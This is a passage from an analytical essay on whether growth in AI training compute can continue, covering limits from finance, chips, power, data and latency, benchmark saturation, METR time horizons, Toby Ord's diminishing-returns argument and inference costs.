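They did not claim to know which of the three problems was most pressing, but thought it almost certain that companies could not manage them all well enough to keep up the previous decade's pace. They expected researchers to rely more on better algorithms and specialised systems. Their example was AlphaFold, which had made great progress on a long-standing biology problem without record-breaking compute.

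Lohn and Musser were right that training compute would not keep doubling every 3.4 months. If it had done so after 2020, the record in February 2025 would have been about $3\times10^{28}$ FLOP, and Grok-3 used less than a fiftieth of that. But they also expected a shift away from using ever more compute, and the leading laboratories kept using more.

phdead's forecast of the same year was about money and hardware. The largest training runs cost around ten million dollars, Moore's law was fading, and companies were close to the limit of what they would spend on services that earned nothing. phdead therefore ruled out another thousandfold increase in the size of models like that of the previous four years, and added that nobody was willing to spend billions of dollars on a training run "yet". One reader took this to mean that PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, was about as large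 as models would get for the foreseeable future, and phdead agreed with the summary.

Other readers were less sure. One thought bigger budgets were unlikely but possible, if more useful models earned money that paid for larger ones. Another pointed out that researchers had barely begun to train on video, and had felt little need to look for cleverer techniques while making transformers larger kept working.

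PaLM took about $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about $5\times10^{26}$, 200 times as much. If compute had grown fivefold a year, a run with a thousand times PaLM's compute would have come in the summer of 2026, but there is no public figure to show whether it did. phdead's literal claim was about size, and no published model has close to a thousand times PaLM's parameters. The remark about billions also held for some time, since even the most advanced models of 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars each.

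phdead had left out the first reader's loop of revenue and spending. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

A year after phdead, Brian, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar argument about chips, saying that the gains from moving neural networks to GPUs and writing low-level code for exactly the operations they use were available only once. He expected the cost of large arrays of chips to become the main constraint, and quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that training a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active for every word, would cost about $300 million. Training one ten times larger would cost about $30 billion and take more than two years even on a million chips. The cost rises a hundredfold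 because the training data grows along with the model.

His forecast held for about a year. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips took over the market. Many designers also avoided the expensive case in the estimate by building models that use only some of their parameters for each word.

### Money

In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez thought absolute limits on compute were far away. The largest runs used hardware that had cost a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing hardware of every kind. Spending on AI chips and data centres alone is now approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies account for nearly $700 billion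 of capital spending in 2026, and that this still doesn't buy enough compute to meet demand.

These companies have so far paid for much of the growth out of their own earnings, but this source of money is nearing its limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on lenders and investors.

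Lenders have been willing. When Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan:

- **Chips.** Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google TPUs, which a special company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the sale, covers much of the loss on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying.
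- **Buildings.** Five data-centre projects raised $15.2 billion, with Google partly guaranteeing the rent.

Most of the lenders with Broadcom's guarantee accepted 5.75% interest, while those without it, who are also repaid last, wanted 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. These loan terms are good evidence for the next year or two, but they come from one company during a boom. The guarantors are also suppliers, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt both them and the borrower.

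A laboratory can also increase its compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed. OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, so its stock roughly quadrupled each year. The world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together held 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of that year. If they started with 20% and their combined stock quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

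Once they can't take a larger share of the world's compute, their own can grow only as fast as the total. Fourfold annual growth would then require investment to more than double every year, even as chips improve. If investment were $1 trillion in 2027, doubling every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, makes the same argument and predicts that the current pace will end around 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

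The labs' spending was still climbing in late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

### Chips, power and data

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each scarce resource would allow by 2030:

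| Resource | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power at a single site | $10^{28}$ to $3\times10^{29}$ |
| Electric power across several sites | $2\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{30}$ |
| Chips | $10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$ |
| Data | $6\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ |
| Delays within and between chips | $3\times10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

Taking these together, Epoch AI judged that a run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP was likely feasible, and that companies would be limited first by power and then by chips. Such a run would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4, a level that fivefold growth a year would reach in early 2029. Epoch AI's 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, is slightly more optimistic and projects models with a thousand times the compute of the largest that existed at the time. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, commissioned the update.

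**Chips.** The study found that the bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and the advanced packaging that joins the two, rather than the processors themselves. Epoch AI expected planned factories to make 100 million H100 equivalents available for training by 2030 (range 20 million to 400 million). That now looks plausible, because manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and at the update's growth rate of 2.3-fold a year the total would pass 500 million by the end of 2029.

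New capacity is nevertheless growing more slowly than before. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two chip generations. Demand has exceeded supply, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in 2026.

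The compute used per training run can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a while, because each run uses only a small part of that supply. In 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity, according to Epoch AI. If compute per run grows four- to fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.3-fold, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after five to seven years. Longer runs would postpone that date, but AI companies also need chips to serve their customers, so the practical limit would come sooner.

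**Power.** Training Llama 3.1 405B required about 27 megawatts, for 16,000 chips at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. A run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to halve the energy needed again, and the work to be spread over three times as long. The larger run would then need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts. A later estimate by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, is 4 to 16 gigawatts.

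Six gigawatts is only half a percent of America's generating capacity, but it is very hard to deliver to one place. A large aluminium smelter uses about one gigawatt, and Grand Coulee Dam, one of the country's largest power stations, can produce 6.8 gigawatts. The largest AI data centres of 2026 are approaching one gigawatt. Companies could split a training run between several sites, each drawing on its own part of the grid, if the connections between them are fast enough.

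So far construction has kept pace. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest site now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If its chips did useful work 40% of the time, as Llama's did, it could perform about $5\times10^{27}$ FLOP in 100 days, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. Fivefold annual growth from Grok-3 would put the largest training run at about $7\times10^{27}$ FLOP in November 2026, so the hardware exists to stay close to the trend. Meta plans a site with more than twice Colossus 2's capacity by January 2028.

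**Data.** The indexed web contains about 500 trillion words. After allowing for low-quality text, repeated use of good text, and images and video, Epoch AI expected the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) to be available by 2030. Compute grows roughly with the square of the data, so this 50-fold range in data corresponds to a more than 3,000-fold range in compute. Five times the compute therefore needs only about 2.2 times the data, and the datasets of general-purpose models have recently grown 2.7-fold a year.

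High-quality human writing will run out first, by about 2029 according to *Slowdown After 2028*. Epoch AI agrees that human text may run out, but thinks that models can produce much of their own training data by working through problems and learning from the successful attempts. *Slowdown After 2028* points to signs that such training mostly draws out abilities the model already had, in which case compute spent on it would be a poor substitute for new data. This question is unsettled, which makes data the least certain of the limits.

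### How long a run can take

A longer training run spreads the work over more days, so it needs fewer chips and less power. The length of notable training runs has grown by about 20% a year since 2010. At that rate, runs would grow from the 100 days often guessed for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 to a year by about 2030. Epoch AI doubts that runs will get much longer than a year, because the methods used to build the model would be outdated by the time training finished.

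Adding chips also stops shortening a run at some point. In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples and then adjusts its parameters, and the next step can't start until the adjustment is complete. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel, but beyond a certain size the extra examples hardly improve the adjustment. The run therefore can't be shorter than the number of steps multiplied by the shortest possible time for each, however many chips a company owns. This is the "latency wall", and it accounts for the last row of the table.

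The congestion that Lohn and Musser worried about would begin well before the wall. When more chips share the same training step, each does less arithmetic between exchanges of data and spends more time waiting. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimates that these delays become serious at $2\times10^{28}$ FLOP and puts the wall at $2\times10^{31}$. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach the lower figure in late 2027. Much larger batches might remove the problem if researchers find ways to make them useful.

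### Where the compute has gone since early 2025

There is little evidence that single training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since early 2025. Grok 4 used barely more compute than Grok-3, which came out five months earlier. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5 from that February. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little data on closed models released after early 2025, and some of its estimates are guesses. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, it gives a "speculative" range from $5\times10^{25}$ to $2\times10^{26}$ FLOP. There seems to be no public estimate for the leading closed models of 2026.

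OpenAI had about four times as many H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 as a year before, so it did not run short of chips in this period. It and its rivals found other uses for them, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can improve a model without the expense of first training a much larger one from scratch. Laboratories also use chips for experiments, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, they test many training methods on a smaller scale before committing to a big run. The same article says that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people attribute this to a lack of algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had made.

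The third use is running the models for customers. Demand for the models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Chips used to serve customers are not available for training, but the revenue from those customers pays for the next data centre.

A pause in the growth of the largest runs would therefore have at least two possible explanations. Companies may have reached a limit, or they may have found that the same compute is more useful elsewhere. The rapid growth in their total compute favours the second explanation for 2025. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the largest runs started growing again in 2026.

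### What slower growth would do to error

If halving the error takes $N$ times the compute and compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait for a halving is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln N}{\ln g}$$

The 2022 regression on published ImageNet models estimated $N$ at about 5,800. If compute grows fivefold a year, the wait is $8.67/1.61$, or a little over five years. The table also includes the low estimate from Baidu's experiments and the highest one from the 2020 regressions.

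| Yearly growth in compute | Halving takes 34 times | Halving takes 5,800 times | Halving takes 16,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5-fold (Amodei and Hernandez's trend) | 1.4 years | 3.5 years | 4 years |
| 5-fold (since 2020) | 2.2 years | 5.4 years | 6 years |
| 2.5-fold (new AI chips since 2024) | 3.8 years | 9.5 years | 11 years |
| 49% (cheaper chips since 2023, fixed budget) | 9 years | 22 years | 24 years |
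| 35% (assumed rate for cheaper chips) | 12 years | 29 years | 32 years |

The assumed 35% lies between the recent 49% and the roughly 30% that Epoch AI gives as the historical rate. With better hardware alone, a five-year wait becomes nearly thirty years. These estimates don't account for better algorithms or the error floor.

The slowdown would be gradual. A company that stopped increasing its budget would still add chips faster than old ones wore out, so its total compute would keep growing for some years, and it could also devote more of that compute to a single run. Eventually, training compute would grow at about the rate that hardware improves. A thousandfold increase takes just over four years if compute grows fivefold a year, but 23 years if it grows 35% a year, which is why *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that repeating this decade's scale-up would take until about 2050.

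## What has progress looked like since ImageNet levelled off?

Since the best ImageNet error settled near 9% in 2022, general-purpose models have mastered one new benchmark after another, often within about a year of its release. They still fail some visual tasks that almost any adult finds easy, such as counting the rings of one colour in a picture. Measures that combine many tests rose faster after early 2024 and had not clearly slowed by late 2026. Each further gain still takes far more compute than the last, but growth in training compute alone can't explain the pace of progress.

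### Classifying ImageNet without its labels

The record-setting ImageNet networks learned the 1,000 classes from labelled examples, whereas CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images paired with ordinary text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text.

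At each training step the networks process a batch of $N$ pairs and compare every image with every text. Let $u_i$ be the list for image $i$ and $v_j$ the list for text $j$, both scaled to length 1. The model's probability that image $i$ belongs with text $j$ is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{\,u_i \cdot v_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\,u_i \cdot v_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the model prefers the closest match. Training raises the probability of the true pairs, and so lowers that of the mismatched ones.

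To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes one caption for each class, such as "a photo of a strawberry", and takes the caption with the highest probability. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on any labelled ImageNet examples. CLIP's top-1 error was about 24%, the same as that of the original ResNet-50, which had trained on all 1.28 million labelled examples.

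However, CLIP was a real improvement that the ImageNet score did not show. It was much more robust to changes in the kind of picture than ImageNet-trained networks with the same score, probably because it had no chance to learn ImageNet's labelling habits, which help only on the official test.

CLIP can only choose among supplied captions. Newer systems feed the output of an image network into a language model, which can answer free-form questions about a picture. To test one, researchers write questions with a single short answer and usually have a second model judge whether the reply matches it. They also have to check that the system needs the picture to answer the questions. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models got 42.9% on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images, without seeing the images.

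### Visual tasks that people find easy

Chen and colleagues wrote 388 questions based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. The questions involve tasks such as following a line through a tangle, finding the odd shape out, or picturing a solid from another side. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while adults scored 94.1%. In a small pilot, it scored about 20 percentage points below six-year-olds. The same model had scored 92.8% on MMMU. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven and also found a large gap on elementary tasks.

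| Benchmark | Date | Tasks | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | January 2026 | tracing lines, matching shapes, picturing solids | 49.7% | 94.1% |
| VIA-Bench | February 2026 | optical illusions and odd scenes | 69.2% | 93.3% |
| HumanSightBench | November 2026 | counting, reading, tracing, judging directions | 65.6%, best of three tries | 100%, by selection |

The VIA-Bench figures come from *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), which tested more than 20 models on over 1,000 questions.

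The 65.6% in the last row needs the most care to interpret. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions that three people had each answered correctly, then removed those that models had already mastered. The remaining 2,876 are a sample of what models find hard, so the score doesn't measure how often a model misreads everyday pictures. However, a model got credit if any one of its three answers was right, so its average accuracy on a single try could be as low as 22%.

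The 65.6% score is from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 37.2% of the same questions. Astra improved on Sol from 28% to 84% at tracing lines but only from 10.7% to 27.5% at counting, which was still the best counting score of the eight models. For one picture with 106 rings of the same colour, Astra gave counts of 56, 78 and 121. In another picture, all four models that Su and colleagues examined read the invented word "cirto" in a cartoon bubble as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", apparently substituting a likely word for the printed one.

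Scores on BabyVision have risen too, though the evidence is weak. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 68.5% for Kimi K2.6 in June 2026, but Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, reported that score itself, and some of its staff helped write the benchmark. The same model solved only 42.2% of HumanSightBench.

Image generation has improved so much that a different kind of test, whether people can spot generated pictures, has little room left to measure progress. According to Epoch AI, American adults could tell whether a picture came from an early version of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure is 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

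### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark soon becomes too easy to measure progress, so Epoch AI combines 41 of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, chosen so that the expected scores

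$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

come as close as possible to the real ones. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two, which makes it possible to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have no test in common.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 12%, and models at 150, 160, 170 and 180 should score 50%, 88%, 98.2% and 99.8%. Capability rises by ten points each time, but the gain in score shrinks from 38 percentage points to less than two. The scores follow the S-shaped curve that srconstantin saw in ImageNet accuracy, even though progress in capability has not slowed.

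Epoch AI estimated that the best index score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace held in the following year, with a gain of 16 points in 13 months. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026, ahead of 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

The index has no natural unit, though, and a different formula would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. The choice of benchmarks would also explain part of the acceleration if the newer ones lean towards mathematics and code. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and write out long chains of working before they answer, are especially good at those subjects.

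A high index score also doesn't mean a model can do an employee's work well. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of staff. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the index at the time.

### How long a benchmark lasts

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks now tend to saturate within one to three years. Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. The best models scored 3.0% in May 2025. By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 85.0% and ranked second, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

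| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% (1998) | 99.79% (2013) | 15 years |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 71.8% (2010) | 97.75% (2017) | 7 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | at least 85.0% (April 2026) | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 months |

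FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, some of which Epoch AI corrected or removed between the two dates. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, but that run used OpenAI's own software features for managing what the model remembers. The table gives the model's score with the standard software that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, uses for every model.

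A benchmark's short life isn't proof of faster progress, because its lifespan also depends on the benchmark itself. In the index's formula, going from 10% to 90% takes $4.4/\alpha_b$ points of capability, where $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. At 15 points a year, that takes about a year and a half with a slope of 0.2 (22 points) and nine months with a slope of 0.4 (11 points). A test whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope and saturates quickly. MNIST lasted partly because researchers kept comparing systems by differences of a few misclassified digits long after the best had passed 99%.

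### Measuring by the length of the task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no ceiling of 100%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

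$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The chance of success is one half at $t = h$, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can do. The model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person.

The time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months since 2024, according to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post by a METR staff member. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found an even shorter doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March, it corrected a mistake that had inflated some recent values.

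METR can no longer say whether the trend is holding. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, METR can't reliably estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to one half. The measure has in effect saturated, which it was designed to avoid.

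The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear goals and automatic scoring. The task times come from people who were new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of a new employee's time. Models did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

### Ord's case for diminishing returns

All of these gains came while laboratories were multiplying their compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the results look impressive over time but poor relative to the resources used. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each improved noticeably on the model before it, but used about 70 times as much compute.

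His main evidence is the graph that persuaded many laboratories to build larger language models. In 2020 OpenAI found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as the 0.05 power of training compute. Turned around, compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy, which Ord defines as 1/loss:

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^{20} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

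Halving the loss, from 6 to 3, takes a million times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, this would take between eight and nine years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Ord said that the field had managed one such halving and might manage another, but a third would probably be "game over".

The factor of a million is correct, but it exaggerates the contrast with ImageNet, where the 2022 regression gave a factor of about 5,800. Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the text that came next. At a loss of 6, the model typically assigns the right continuation a probability of $e^{-6}$, or about one in 400. At a loss of 3, the probability is about one in 20. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 therefore raises that probability about twentyfold, which is a much bigger change than halving an error rate.

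Ord adds that DeepMind's later measurements bend away from a power law, so that each improvement takes even more compute than the formula suggests. An error floor could produce this bend, as it could for Google's vision transformers. Text prediction has such a floor because a writer may continue a sentence in many ways, so nobody can predict the next words perfectly.

He also argues that better algorithms only reduce the compute needed by a constant factor and leave the slope as poor as before. That fits most of the innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested, but the change from LSTMs to transformers made the slope steeper.

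In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, Ord argued more generally that the gains are steady but the inputs grow exponentially, which can't go on forever, and that this growth may be hiding basic faults in how these models learn. Thompson and colleagues made a similar argument about images, and the evidence on training costs supports it. Whether it implies an early slowdown depends on how much of the recent progress came from training compute.

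### The cost of running a model

Ord's second argument is about inference, the compute a model needs each time somebody uses it. Since 2024, laboratories have relied heavily on reinforcement learning. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) claims that most of the benefit comes from teaching models to use longer chains of working. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it has to pay for the longer working every time somebody uses the model.

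His estimate comes from two graphs that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. Using 100 times the inference compute raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half the first, so matching the first through reinforcement learning would mean going twice as far on a logarithmic scale, which is $100^2$, or 10,000, times the training.

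Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference often gives more for the money, but disputes how long the burden lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

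Epoch AI also thinks the 10,000-fold figure is uncertain, because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, the graphs contain only a few points, and newer reinforcement learning methods may have a steeper slope. But it admits that its own estimate may overstate how fast the cost of real work is falling, since small models that learn by imitating large ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be less dependable elsewhere.

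Ord and Epoch AI are mostly discussing different costs. Ord looks at the cost of achieving a result for the first time, and Epoch AI looks at the cost of achieving the same result later. The same difference appeared on ImageNet, where the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years while new records required ever larger training runs.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks. If a model uses twice as much compute on a task that would take a person twice as long, its cost relative to the person hasn't changed. Models can't keep using more compute on the same task, but Redwood Research thinks this probably accounts for less of the recent progress than larger tasks do.

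### Small errors in long tasks

A small fall in error can make a model much more useful. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake at any step ruins it. If the chance of a mistake is $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing $n$ steps is

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a single error makes an attempt fail, a model with a 1% chance of error per step completes a 100-step task in $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of its attempts. With a 0.5% chance, it completes 61%. On a graph of error per step, this improvement is half a percentage point and would hardly show.

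| Error per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 0.25% | 78% | 8% | 277 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

The last column grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so every halving of the error doubles the length of task the model can manage. Returns can therefore diminish steadily on one measure while another grows exponentially. Ord allows for this when he writes that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures.

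METR's data suggest that the model is too simple. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. If its failures came from independent slips, it should have succeeded about half the time on every task of roughly that length. But it always succeeded on a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. Much of its failure must come from tasks it can't do at all. An AI model can also notice a mistake and fix it, so an error at one step need not ruin the whole task.

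The same formula implies that a model with a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes, a seventieth as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, but the 99% horizon would matter much more than the 50% one for work such as driving.

Customers are at least paying for the improvement. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, three times the rate of a year before. Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely even double it in a year. This fits Ord's suggestion that money may scale better than accuracy, though revenue also depends on price, marketing and how quickly companies adopt a new tool.

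### How much of this came from compute?

METR's time horizon has been doubling every four months. In the simple model of a long task, doubling the horizon means halving the error per step. At fivefold growth a year, training compute rises by a factor of only about 1.7 in four months. If compute growth were the only cause, that increase would have been enough to halve the error. On ImageNet, even the most favourable experiments needed about 30 times the compute to halve the error. Unless text and code respond to compute in a completely different way, most of the gain in time horizons came from something other than growth in training compute.

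Reinforcement learning is one of several possible explanations for the faster pace. It was a tiny part of the compute budget in 2024, so laboratories could increase it much faster than the budget as a whole. If its share went from 1% to 50%, it would grow 50-fold on top of any growth in the total, but this could happen only once. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts for this reason that the trend will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's index had shown no such slowdown by September 2026, and METR's tasks can't establish whether one has occurred.

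Training figures also leave out the compute used for longer chains of reasoning at inference. The hardware for this has improved quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power, because generating text depends heavily on the speed of memory and of the links between chips.

Better ways of using a model can also substitute for a larger one. CSET extrapolated one model's trend and projected that a billion-dollar version would pass about 80% of a test and a trillion-dollar version 90%. The record was already above both figures because people had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

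The most direct evidence is Globaia's second-hand summary of an investigation that METR carried out at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that about 80% of the speed-up in October came from AI helping the researchers.

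That finding concerns the acceleration, and the earlier pace of progress may still have depended heavily on compute. The models that assist researchers also depend on compute, since they came out of large training runs and need chips to run. No public experiment separates the causes of progress on the visual tasks. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute, new data and new methods each contributed to the jump in line tracing from 28% to 84%, or why counting improved so much less.
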